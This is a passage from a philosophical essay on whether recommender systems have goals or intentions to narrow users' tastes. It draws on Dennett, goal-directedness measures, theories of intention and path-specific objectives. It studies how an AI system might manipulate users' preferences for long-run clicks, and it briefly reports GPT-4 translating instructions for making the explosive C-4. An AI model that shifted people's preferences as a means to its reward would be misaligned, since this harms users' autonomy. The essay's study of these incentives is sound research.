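It follows that the recommender has the goal. Someone who accepts Dennett's theory accepts the first premise, and the other two depend on the facts. The third premise requires more than a real pattern of users' tastes narrowing. It may be a true and compact summary of a log that the recommender shows people things that narrow their tastes. But it may also be a true and compact summary that the recommender shows people videos with bright thumbnails, and few would conclude from this that it has the goal of showing them bright images.

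The third premise could be true whether narrow tastes are the recommender's final goal or only a means to clicks. Russell's argument requires only the weaker claim that they are a means.

### Three hypotheses about the two-taste example

Three hypotheses could describe a recommender in the two-taste example. The one-day hypothesis is that it is a rational agent that wants a click today. The ten-day hypothesis is that it is a rational agent that wants as many clicks as possible over ten days and knows how tastes change. The table hypothesis is that it has no goals and follows a fixed list of responses, such as showing a varied feed to a user with broad taste and a series to a user with narrow taste.

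In the second version of the example, the one-day and ten-day hypotheses both predict the series for every user on every day. Only the ten-day hypothesis gives the recommender a reason to want its users' tastes to narrow, but that reason adds no predictions. The recommendations therefore can't favor either the ten-day hypothesis or the simpler one-day hypothesis, however many users an observer watches.

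In the first version, the one-day hypothesis predicts the varied feed for a user with broad tastes. The ten-day hypothesis predicts the series for the first eight days and then, if the user's taste is still broad, the varied feed. Showing the series to such users is therefore evidence for the longer horizon. Switching on day nine, when too little time is left for narrower tastes to bring in more clicks, is evidence that the recommender narrows tastes for the sake of clicks. If narrow tastes were its final goal, it would go on showing the series. A long-horizon goal similarly predicts the polarising phase in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.

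The table hypothesis predicts everything correctly in both versions, because any model that always responds the same way to the same input is equivalent to some table. In an example this small, the table is also the simplest description, since the goals are no shorter and using them also requires knowing the click probabilities. A goal doesn't shorten the description of a thermostat either. We can say equally briefly that it wants the room at 20 degrees or that it switches on the heating below 20.

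A real recommender has too many combinations of user and item for anyone to write out the table, but the design stance is a stronger rival to the intentional stance. X's formula calculates the scores from a model's predictions, without any assumption about what the model wants. Saying that a supervised recommender "wants today's reactions" does little more than paraphrase this formula. To be useful, a goal of shifting preferences would have to explain something that the design doesn't, such as a persistent error. It would begin to be useful if a model kept overestimating clicks only for items that narrow tastes.

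The intentional stance is more useful with a long-horizon recommender. An observer who knows that the recommender is designed to show the item with the highest estimated long-run reward still can't tell much about which item that will be. But an observer who asks what an agent would do to maximise clicks over the long run can work out, as Russell did, that narrowing users' tastes might bring more clicks.

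### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between stances into a calculation. They describe a *device* directly, as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by a goal, together with the assumption that it usually takes one of the best actions for that goal. Let M_d be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the devices under consideration, and M_g its probability averaged over all the agents. If an observer starts out with no preference between the two kinds of description, Bayes' rule gives

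P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The averaging penalises flexible hypotheses. A set of devices that could account for almost any behaviour gives only a small probability to each.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving about a grid with four coloured balloons. The method classified the triangle as a device when it ran in circles for 25 steps, and as an agent when it went straight to a balloon. It also classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, because few simple devices would have got there at all. It classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device. A rule about turning when a wall is in front covers that behaviour, though one might also say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls. This last result is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because the only goals considered were the four balloons,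 so the method never tested the hypothesis of an agent that wanted to avoid walls.

The same formulas apply to the two-taste example. Suppose a myopic model in the first version shows the varied feed to one broad-taste user for ten days, and the only goal under consideration is today's clicks. The probability of this behaviour is 1/11 for both agents and devices, so the observer learns nothing about which the model is. Now suppose the log covers five days with a broad-taste user, who gets the varied feed, and five with a narrow-taste user, who gets the series. The probability for agents is still 1/11, because one goal accounts for all ten choices. A device needs a separate response for each taste, so its probability is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. The probability that the model is an agent rises to 77%.

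The philosopher Jonathan Bennett describes a similar idea, called the "unity condition", in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different signals, and a physiological account is unlikely to reveal anything that all these behaviours share and others lack. Attributing a goal to the animal is justified because it groups these behaviours together. A deployed model can meet this condition even though its parameters are fixed. Orseau and colleagues make the same point about the policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. The network only reacts to the current position, but "it wants to win" is a much simpler description than its long list of weights.

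In the second version, the model shows the series to both users. This behaviour is equally probable whether its goal is today's clicks or ten days' clicks, so the odds between the two don't change. If its only goal were to narrow tastes, it would have no reason to prefer either option for a user whose taste is already narrow, and each of its five choices for that user would be a coin toss. The log is therefore 32 times less probable on this hypothesis than on either of the others. Ordinary recommendations can be strong evidence against narrowing as the sole final goal while leaving open whether it is a means to later clicks.

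### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they measure how strongly a system's behaviour points to a goal instead of sorting systems into two kinds. They mention that one might suspect a recommender of trying to influence users' preferences without knowing in which direction.

Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, works as follows. Take a utility function U. For every expected utility that a system could achieve, find the policy that achieves it while otherwise choosing as randomly as possible. For a single decision, such a policy picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility). The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the policy picks the best option ever more reliably. Then find the β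 that best predicts what the system actually does. MEG is the improvement over guessing at random:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( ln π_β(choice | what the system observes) − ln(1/number of options) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, π_β is the predicted one, and the sum runs over all its decisions. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can go towards some cheese or away from it. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, its MEG with respect to getting cheese is 0.19. If it always does, its MEG is ln 2 (about 0.69), the maximum for one choice between two options.

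A myopic model in the first version always shows a broad-taste user the varied feed, so it also scores 0.69 with respect to today's clicks. It scores the same with respect to making the user's taste narrow. The series might narrow the user's taste and the varied feed never does, so the model behaves exactly as it would if its goal were to prevent narrow tastes, and the score counts this because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, even a negative one, leaves the score unchanged. A policy that minimises a utility is therefore as goal-directed as one that maximises it. They defend this because neither extreme is likely to be an accident, but suggest giving the score a minus sign when the policy does worse than random choice. Anyone asking whether a recommender aims to narrow tastes needs the minus sign, since otherwise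 a model that never narrows anyone's taste gets the maximum score.

The table below gives the signed scores over ten days for a user who starts with a broad taste. The maximum score is 10 × ln 2, or 6.93. MEG applies directly to the total of ten days' clicks. For the two one-day goals, the calculation treats each day as a separate decision, uses the same β throughout, and adds up the results.

| Goal ascribed to the model | Myopic model, first version | Long-horizon model, first version | Either model, second version |
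|---|---|---|---|
| A click today | 6.93 | 2.64 | 6.93 |
| Clicks over ten days | 0.03 | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| A narrow taste tomorrow | −6.93 | 1.92 | 3.09 |

In the first version, the measure identifies the right goal for each model. The myopic model's score for ten-day clicks is close to zero because its 5.0 clicks barely exceed the 4.85 it would get by choosing at random. In the second version, the two click goals tie at the maximum because they predict the same choices.

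The last row shows how easy the measure is to misread. In the second version, the myopic model scores 3.09 for narrowing tastes, even though it has no control incentive on them. The score is positive because a goal of narrowing tastes would predict the series on each day that the user's taste is still broad, which is about four and a half days out of ten on average. MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG measures the evidence that certain variables provide about a goal. A score therefore cannot prove that the goal exists or rule it out.

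They also prove that if a decision affects an outcome only through an intermediate variable, the system appears at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the outcome, so a means can look like a final goal. Suppose a recommender's only goal were to get clicks from tomorrow onwards. Today's choice affects those clicks only through tomorrow's taste, so the recommender would appear at least as goal-directed towards changing tastes as towards getting clicks. In the two-taste example, today's click makes it possible to tell the difference, because it gives the recommender a reason for its choice that doesn't depend on changing tastes.

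Computing MEG requires running other policies in the same environment to find out what each would have achieved, so a log alone is not enough. A platform could do this on a small share of its users, but outside researchers usually could not.

### Success by accident

Suppose a rock rolls down a hill and lodges in a broken pipe, stopping the leak. An agent that wanted to stop the leak would have done the same. If a system has whatever goals would make its behaviour rational, the rock seems to have the goal of stopping the leak.

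Dennett's reply to the lectern case also applies here, since we can predict that the rock will stay where it is without assuming that it has any goal to do with plumbing. MEG gives the same result, a score of zero, because the rock has only one option and no hypothesis can predict its behaviour better than chance. The rock also fails Bennett's condition, because it has no range of different behaviours for the goal to unify.

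A recommender is harder to dismiss, because it has options and treats different users differently, but it can still achieve something by accident. In the second version of the example, the option that narrows tastes is also the one people click, which is not a surprising coincidence when there are only two options. MacDermott and colleagues found that achieving an easy goal is weaker evidence that the system has that goal. When they enlarged the target in a grid world with a cliff from one square to four, the optimal policy's score with respect to reaching it fell from 37.8 to 18.9.

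By the same reasoning, a large service could provide much stronger evidence than the two-taste example. When X ranks about 1,700 posts, a single choice can contribute up to ln 1,700, or 7.4, which is more than all ten days of the example combined. If a recommender repeatedly put first the post, out of 1,700, that would most narrow the user's taste, chance would be a poor explanation. Seeking clicks might still be a good explanation if the posts that most narrowed taste were also the most likely to be clicked. An observer would have to look for cases where those are different posts, or ask what the model would have shown if posts had no effect on tastes, as some definitions of intention require.

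### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples involve systems with impossible tasks, such as a stone that craves cheese but cannot move. These examples are weak objections to MEG, because MEG is zero for any outcome that a system can't affect, and a score of zero means only that there is no evidence of goal-directedness.

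Their point about how specifically to describe a goal is more serious. When a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, we can't tell from that alone whether it wants that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, or whether it would want the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow. Likewise, the second version's log fits a recommender that wants clicks, one that wants clicks from people who also click tomorrow, and one that just wants to show the series. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness reveals how well a system fits the framework an observer brings to it, not a property of the system alone.

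MacDermott and colleagues concede part of this. If the utility function may refer to the system's own actions, every policy that always responds the same way to the same input gets the maximum score, because one can credit it with the goal of doing exactly what it does. If an observer leaves out the variable that the system's goal is about, the score may be misleadingly low. The wall-following triangle shows how much the score depends on the list of goals.

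Dennett argues in *True Believers* that observers are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it succeeds is an objective matter. He imagines Martians who can predict the stock market from the movements of particles. They would predict every finger movement a broker makes to order 500 shares, but they would miss a real pattern if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Likewise, if a ranking model would have put any of a hundred other narrowing series in the same place, an engineer could trace every multiplication in the model and still miss that pattern.

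Attributing goals this way is not arbitrary, because anyone who starts from the same list of goals and the same description of the environment gets the same results. For the long-horizon model, these are 2.64 for one-day clicks and 6.93 for ten-day clicks. The results depend on the goals listed, which is a reason to state them.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the causal models behind MEG describe a single agent in an environment that does not respond strategically. When two agents reason about each other, the calculation quickly becomes intractable. Users who avoid certain videos to protect their recommendations are a real example of this. But a score may still exist in such a case even if it is too hard to compute.

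The objection has more force where two goals fit equally well. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett accepts that two interpretations of a person may be about equally successful and still disagree about what the person will do next, with no deeper fact to decide which is correct. For the second version of the two-taste example, this would mean that there is no fact about whether the deployed model's goal is today's clicks or ten days' clicks. The engineers know which reward they trained it on, but the reward is a fact about the training process. If a myopic and a long-horizon model have both ended up with the rule "always show the series", they behave identically on every input once deployed, and any difference in their goals would have to lie in how they arrive at the answer.

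### Looking for the goal inside the model

According to Dennett, Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also exists as a pattern of structures in the brain. On this view, we could predict a recommender's behaviour perfectly and still not know whether it had the goal of shifting its users' preferences.

Dennett replies that a process can follow a wise rule without containing a statement of it, much as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics. But he still thinks a system's internal organisation matters. The controller of a simple thermostat could just as well regulate the water in a tank, so nothing about it is specifically about heat. If it could also detect people shivering, choose the fuel and check the weather stripping, its internal organisation would have to be much more complex, and it would no longer fit any other job.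 Rich behaviour therefore limits how a system can be organised internally. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test than Dennett's, on which a physical system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can translate the system's states into it. This would exclude interpretations that need a long, contrived translation.

A realist would require more than a representation of the user's current taste, which any good predictor of clicks is likely to contain because current taste affects today's click. The model would also have to represent what the user's taste will become after seeing an item, and the item's score would have to depend on that representation. If researchers could change the representation so that it no longer showed the series narrowing the user's taste, without changing the estimate of today's click, the series should fall in the ranking.

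*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of roughly this kind in a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which had to reach a goal square on a grid. The researchers used probes, small models trained to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. But when the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. A recommender could similarly keep narrowing its users' tastes after this had stopped being useful, and an observer might mistake this for a final goal.

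Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such searches can succeed in general. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. But raw weights are an unpromising place to look, and Arghal and colleagues read the network's activity instead. A better objection is that different systems, or even different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal by different internal means, so a probe may miss the goal because it was designed to detect the wrong ones.

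The simplest long-horizon recommenders are a problem for the realist. A table-based Q-learner of the kind Kasirzadeh and Evans used stores one number for each combination of situation and action. For a broad-taste user on the first day of the first version, a fully trained table would contain 6.79 for the series and 6.46 for the varied feed. These numbers already include the benefit of a narrower taste, but no entry separately represents tomorrow's taste, so a probe would have no such representation to find. If a goal requires a separate representation of the intended outcome, this recommender does not have the goal of narrowing tastes, even though its giving up clicks today is the best behavioural evidence for that goal in the example.

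## Intention: whether the shift is a reason for the choice or a by-product

A model can behave as if it wanted narrow tastes even though the narrowing plays no part in its choices. To tell such a model apart from the one Russell describes, we need to know whether the change in taste is among the reasons for showing the series. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intending to do something in future, doing something intentionally, and the intention *with which* someone acts. Only the last matters here, because the question is whether the recommender shows the series in order to narrow tastes.

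### Intended means and foreseen side effects

Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces an example by the philosopher Michael Bratman. Two pilots want to weaken an enemy. Terror Bomber bombs a school because the children's deaths will terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing that this will also destroy the school next door and kill the children. He has worried a great deal about their deaths and decided that destroying the plant is worth them. The children die in both cases, but their deaths are Terror Bomber's means to victory and an expected side effect of Strategic Bomber's attack.

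Bratman's theory of intention suggests how to tell an intended effect from a by-product. An agent that intends an effect has to work out how to bring it about, rejects plans that conflict with it, and acts to achieve it. Terror Bomber has to find out when the school is full and must reject any manoeuvre that would lead the enemy to evacuate it. Strategic Bomber doesn't have to do either, and would be glad to find the school empty.

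We can apply the same test to the second version of the two-taste example, in which the myopic and long-horizon models make identical choices. Suppose we add a third item, a film that broad-taste users click with probability 0.65, that narrow-taste users ignore, and that doesn't change anyone's taste. The myopic model switches to the film immediately, because 0.65 is more than 0.6. The long-horizon model keeps showing the series until the last day or two, because the film would leave the user's taste broad. Like Terror Bomber, it rejects an otherwise better option that would interfere with the shift.

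Catholic moral philosophers built the doctrine of double effect on this distinction. Under the doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* warns that this does not excuse every unintended harm. The good must be large enough to justify the harm, and the agent must look for less harmful ways to achieve the good. A doctor may not give a patient with kidney stones a lethal dose of morphine, even if the doctor only wants to relieve the pain.

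The encyclopedia also describes two difficulties that matter for recommenders. First, a harm can be so close to the means that it is hard to tell whether it is part of them or a side effect. Someone could argue that the long-horizon model intends only more clicks next week, and that the change in users' preferences is incidental. That is hard to maintain in the two-taste example, where the change in taste causes the later clicks. Second, people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, as the philosopher Joshua Knobe found in experiments. Critics of social media may therefore be too quick to conclude that an algorithm radicalises people on purpose, which is a reason to want a definition that doesn't depend on whether one likes the result.

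### Direct and oblique intent

In law, some side effects count as intended. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) reviews the common-law cases. A person *directly* intends a result if they act in order to cause it, however unlikely they are to succeed. An assassin who fires from very far away and happens to hit the target still intended to hit it. Direct intent also covers the means to that result. In 1960 an English court held that a man who had bribed a mayor to expose corruption had intended to corrupt a public official.

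*Oblique* intent covers side effects that the person knows to be practically certain. In the standard example, someone puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. The bomber's purpose is not to kill the passengers, but he knows they will die if the bomb goes off. Since *R v Woollin*, English judges have directed juries that they may infer intention only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised this. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, later based its test on what would be certain if the plan succeeded, so a bomber who uses an unreliable bomb can still be found to have intended the deaths.

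Ashton turns these rules into definitions for algorithms. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action can cause it, and aims at it. It obliquely intends a result if it directly intends something else and, by its own estimate, the result will almost certainly follow from its action or from the thing it intends. (*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds oblique intent to two earlier formal definitions.)

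The problem is the word "aims", because Ashton allows an aim to be implicit. An agent implicitly aims at a result if it had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause that result. Strategic Bomber could have stayed at home, so he would directly intend the children's deaths. Ashton defends the clause as a description of what courts do when they can't directly observe what a defendant was thinking. But under this clause, nearly every avoidable, foreseen side effect is directly intended, so we can't use it to determine whether a recommender narrows tastes as a means or as a by-product.

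Oblique intent is also awkward to apply to recommenders because the change in taste is only probable. One day of the series narrows a broad taste with probability 0.2, but the probability rises to 0.89 over ten days and nearly 0.99 over twenty, so whether the change is "almost certain" depends on how long the observer watches. The myopic model doesn't estimate tomorrow's taste, so it can't obliquely intend to change it. As Ashton points out, even a long-horizon model may not estimate it if, like Kasirzadeh and Evans's Q-learner, it has no explicit model of the world.

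Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, ask for evidence of planning instead. On their definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They want to distinguish systems that reliably act on their incentives from those that influence people by chance. They stress that a system's intent does not relieve its designers of responsibility, and concede that there is no agreement on what it takes to understand a system as planning. The definition also gives no guidance when a plan has several effects that all count in its favour, as the series does in the second version.

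### What the agent would have done otherwise

A more exact approach is to ask how the agent's choice would change if the world were different. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) begins with a simple test, under which an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. By this test, Strategic Bomber does not intend the harm to the school, because he would have bombed the plant even if the school had been safe.

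The simple test fails when an agent has more than one sufficient reason to act. Suppose Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are about to have lunch, and wants both of them dead. He would still plant it if it could kill only one of them, whichever one that was, so by the simple test he intends neither death.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes such that, if those outcomes were guaranteed to turn out as they would under the action, the agent would have no further reason to prefer the action. For Louis, this set contains both deaths. Which outcomes count as intended depends on what else the agent could have done. Someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and will impress their girlfriend intends both results if the alternative was no job, but intends only to impress her if the alternative was another job with the same pay.

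*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) builds on this approach. In its basic definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that action was also guaranteed to cause the outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and, as he expected, the fire destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, since he would have had no reason to light the fire if he had been sure to get it anyway. But he would still have lit the fire if the car had been sure to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

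An agent can have several joint reasons for a choice. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and none of these reasons would have been enough alone. Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that together pass the test, as long as no smaller part of the set passes by itself. The charity's newsletter, which Alice now also receives, is not intended, because the set passes without it. The definition also has to handle chance. If a spy's signal fails to arrive and a submarine enters a minefield by luck, the spy did not intentionally cause this, even though the spy wanted it. The definition therefore guarantees outcomes only in the circumstances in which the agent's choice matters.

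In symbols, let π be the policy the agent follows, π̂ an alternative, and U its total utility. The agent intends the outcomes in a set Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with the outcomes in Y fixed as π would have produced them]

and no smaller set will do. The expectations use the agent's own picture of the world, so an agent can't intend an effect that it doesn't believe it can influence.

Ward and colleagues illustrate the definition with a recommender. A user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the recommender knows which. It can show comedy, drama or something addictive. The user watches anything that is addictive or matches their preference, and the recommender gets one point if they watch. Suppose it shows addictive content to everyone. If the user were guaranteed to watch anyway, any other policy would be just as good, so the recommender intentionally causes the user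 to watch. Now suppose that the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which earns the recommender even more. The recommender doesn't intend the user to fall asleep, because it can't influence whether that happens. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending to bring about a particular result gives the opposite, wrong answer. It requires the intended result to be the best one possible, so the recommender would intend the user to watch only when the user was asleep.

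The example establishes less about addictive content than one might expect, because showing each user their preferred genre also earns one point every time. Addictive content therefore has no advantage over that policy that a guarantee could remove. The recommender's utility gives it a reason to get the user to watch, but no reason to choose addictive content over the preferred genre. In the first version of the two-taste example, by contrast, no policy that leaves tastes alone does as well as one that shifts them.

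### Two tests on the long-horizon model

In both versions of the two-taste example, the long-horizon model shows a broad-taste user the series. The simple test is to work out what the model would show if the series had no effect on taste. In the first version, the series would then earn 4.0 clicks over ten days and the varied feed 5.0, so the model would switch to the varied feed. In the second version, the series would earn 6.0 and the varied feed 5.0, so the model would keep showing the series. By this test, the model intends to narrow the user's taste in the first version, while in the second the narrowing is a by-product.

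Ward and colleagues' test leaves the series as it is and improves the alternative. The natural alternative is to show the varied feed for as long as the user's taste is broad, and the series if it ever becomes narrow. Suppose the user's taste is guaranteed to narrow under this policy exactly when it would have narrowed under the series. On average it is then broad for 4.46 of the ten days and narrow for 5.54. The alternative earns

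4.46 × 0.5 + 5.54 × 0.9 = 7.21 clicks.

One can also guarantee the early clicks, so that on each day when the series would have been shown to a user whose taste was still broad, the user clicks just as they would have clicked on it.

| Expected clicks over ten days | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Series every day | 6.77 | 7.66 |
| Alternative, nothing guaranteed | 5.00 | 5.00 |
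| Alternative, change in taste guaranteed | 7.21 | 7.21 |
| Alternative, early clicks guaranteed | 4.55 | 5.45 |
| Alternative, both guaranteed | 6.77 | 7.66 |

In the first version, guaranteeing the change in taste is enough, since 7.21 is more than 6.77. The model shows the series for the sake of that change, even though it gets fewer clicks in the meantime. (The result is the same for the slightly better plan that returns to the varied feed at the end, with 7.20 clicks against 6.79.) In the second version, guaranteeing the change is not enough, since 7.21 is less than 7.66. Guaranteeing only the early clicks is not enough either, but guaranteeing both makes the two policies equal. So on Ward and colleagues' definition, the model shows the series for two joint reasons, to get the early clicks and to narrow the user's taste.

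The two tests therefore disagree about the second version, and Ward and colleagues' verdict is more plausible. The model is in the same position as Louis, because without the effect on taste it would still show the series for the early clicks. But if we instead remove the early advantage, by supposing that broad-taste users click the series and the varied feed equally often, the series still earns 7.21 clicks to the alternative's 5.00. The simple test therefore makes the early clicks a by-product too, which leaves the model with no reason for showing the series. Moreover, of the 2.66 clicks that the series gains over the alternative, 2.21 come from the change in taste and only 0.45 from the early clicks. It would be odd to call the larger advantage a by-product when the model took both into account.

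This verdict depends on treating early clicks as a separate outcome. If an analyst combines all ten days' clicks, guaranteeing the total is sufficient, and the smallest set no longer includes the change in taste. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have the same problem with a student who studies both for good grades and for the job they will bring. In their simplest model, the student doesn't intend to get the job, because guaranteeing the grades guarantees the job. Once they add a variable for the student's sense of accomplishment, the student intends both. They accept that intention depends on the choice of model. In the two-taste example, there is good reason to separate the clicks, since only the later gains depend on a change in taste. The problem doesn't arise in the first version, because guaranteeing the change in taste is sufficient however one groups the clicks.

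### The myopic model intends no shift

In the first version, the myopic model shows broad-taste users the varied feed, which doesn't shift their taste, so it has no shift to intend. It doesn't intend to keep their taste broad either. It would show them the varied feed even if the series were guaranteed to leave their taste broad, since the series would still get fewer clicks today.

In the second version, the myopic model narrows its users' tastes, but by both tests this is a by-product. If the series had no effect on taste, the model would still show it, because a user with broad taste clicks it with probability 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the varied feed. If the varied feed were guaranteed to produce narrow taste tomorrow, the model would still choose the series, because the varied feed would still get only 0.5 clicks today. Guaranteeing today's click is enough to make the options equal,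 so today's click is the model's only reason for showing the series.

This result also follows without any numbers. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its causal diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on that outcome, and the myopic model's diagram admits none on tomorrow's taste. The converse does not hold, since an agent may have such an incentive and still follow its policy for other reasons.

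So although the two models behave identically in the second version, only one shows the series partly to narrow tastes. Telling them apart requires knowing how each model evaluates its options or, as with the film, seeing what it does when the options change.

### Would training have selected the same model?

Ward and colleagues also propose inferring an agent's intentions from behaviour alone, by guaranteeing an outcome in the real environment and seeing whether the agent changes what it does. They apply this test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. An agent trained only on levels with the coin at the far right kept running right even when the experimenters put a coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not by itself its reason for running right. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

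Guaranteeing an outcome can affect a choice in other ways than by settling that outcome. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues also consider another explanation, that the added sentence alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about.

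The obstacle is more basic with a recommender. The CoinRun agent could see the coin, but the model in the two-taste example receives only the user's present taste, so it cannot be told that tomorrow's taste is already settled. Its parameters are also fixed. If the series stopped narrowing tastes tomorrow, the deployed long-horizon model would keep showing it in both versions until the engineers trained a new one. The test works only if we ask which model would have come out of training in the changed environment.

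In 2021, two users of the Effective Altruism Forum discussed this question in the comments on *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*. One of them, reallyeli, saw no evidence that an algorithm "intentionally" radicalises people to get more clicks in the long run, rather than simply showing people the extreme content they click on, which then happens to radicalise them. On 27 May, SamClarke asked what would count as a current model doing something intentionally. The deployed model is the one that best minimised the loss during training. If changing users' preferences is a good way to do that, SamClarke argued, it doesn't matter whether the model means to.

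Reallyeli agreed that "intentionally" was unclear and asked instead whether the best explanation of why this model minimises the loss involves its effect on users' preferences. As a test, reallyeli imagined that extreme political content did not make people's views more predictable, and asked whether training would still select a model that showed as much of it. Reallyeli guessed that it would, because such content also gets clicks in the short term.

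This is a better question than the one about the model's intentions, because training has a definite result that one could in principle check. It applies the simple test to training instead of to the model. If the series didn't narrow tastes, long-horizon training would select a different model in the first version of the two-taste example, but the same model in the second. In effect, reallyeli's guess is that real platforms resemble the second version. That may well be right, but it doesn't by itself show that the effect on preferences plays no part in the explanation. That conclusion follows for a myopic recommender, but for a long-horizon one, the short-term clicks and the effect on preferences might each be sufficient, as Rufus's death and Sibella's were for Louis.

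To find out, one would also have to remove the short-term advantage. Reallyeli had suggested a similar test the month before, in which the algorithm chooses between an item that people are likely to click and one that fewer people would click but that polarises those who do. The first version of the two-taste example offers this choice. If a recommender picked the polarising item, its choice would be hard to explain by short-term clicks, though reallyeli wasn't sure that a natural example of such an item exists.

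SamClarke's point also needs a qualification. Ordinary supervised training gives a model no credit for changing preferences, so the shift can't explain why training produced that model, even if it made users easier to predict.

### Training a recommender not to use preferences as a means

If the worry is that a recommender uses people's preferences as a means to its goal, designers could try to remove its reason to influence those preferences while still letting it plan ahead in other ways. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose a method for this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Their main example is users' preferences. Few people would want to specify which political views a recommender should encourage.

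A *path-specific objective* counts only the reward that doesn't come through the delicate part of the environment, which here is users' preferences. To calculate it, the designers replace those preferences with the values they would have had under some default action, and let everything else respond to the agent's choice. They can estimate those values by simulating a policy they trust, assuming a rule for how preferences normally develop, or freezing preferences as they are now.

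Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the idea with an agent fetching ice cream. The long way earns 1 point, because the ice cream melts. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. With a path-specific objective that treats the person as still on the path, pushing gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. It still takes the short way if the person falls in for some other reason, so it adapts to the delicate part of the world, here the person's position, but has no reason to change it.

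In the two-taste example, the natural default is the varied feed, under which a broad taste stays broad. A long-horizon model with a path-specific objective therefore evaluates the series as if it had no effect on taste, which is the same calculation as in the simple test. In the first version, the model shows the varied feed, gets nearly 1.8 fewer clicks than the 6.79 it could have had, and leaves the user's taste unchanged. In the second version, it still shows the series every day and narrows the user's taste with probability 0.89, because the new objective removes only one of its two reasons for showing the series and the other is enough to produce the same recommendations.

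The method is also hard to apply. Beyond a single time step, no experiment on users can identify the path-specific effect without further assumptions, because the effect depends on a combination that never occurs, in which the agent acts one way while preferences develop as if it had acted another. A platform would need a simulator of its users that it had reason to trust.

### An experiment in which the drift slowed but did not stop

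Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their method in a simulation designed by Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click become more likely to return, and users grow more interested in the types of article they are shown. Twenty neural-network recommenders learn to predict clicks, and every ten steps population-based training uses a score to choose which recommenders to copy. The researchers changed this score, calculating it as if users' preferences had developed without the recommender's influence, in each of the three ways described above. They did not treat users' loyalty as delicate, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service.

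Over 2,000 steps, all three variants reduced the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training. The variant that simulated a random recommender as its default did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell and loyalty changed as much as before, so the method affected roughly what it was meant to. Preferences still drifted because people in this simulation come to like what they see, and an accurate recommender shows them the same topic again and again. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift.

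Krueger and colleagues' own remedy regularly moves recommenders to different groups of users. This slowed learning, so preferences drifted less at first, and the remedy would have looked successful in a shorter experiment. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences ended up drifting more than without it.

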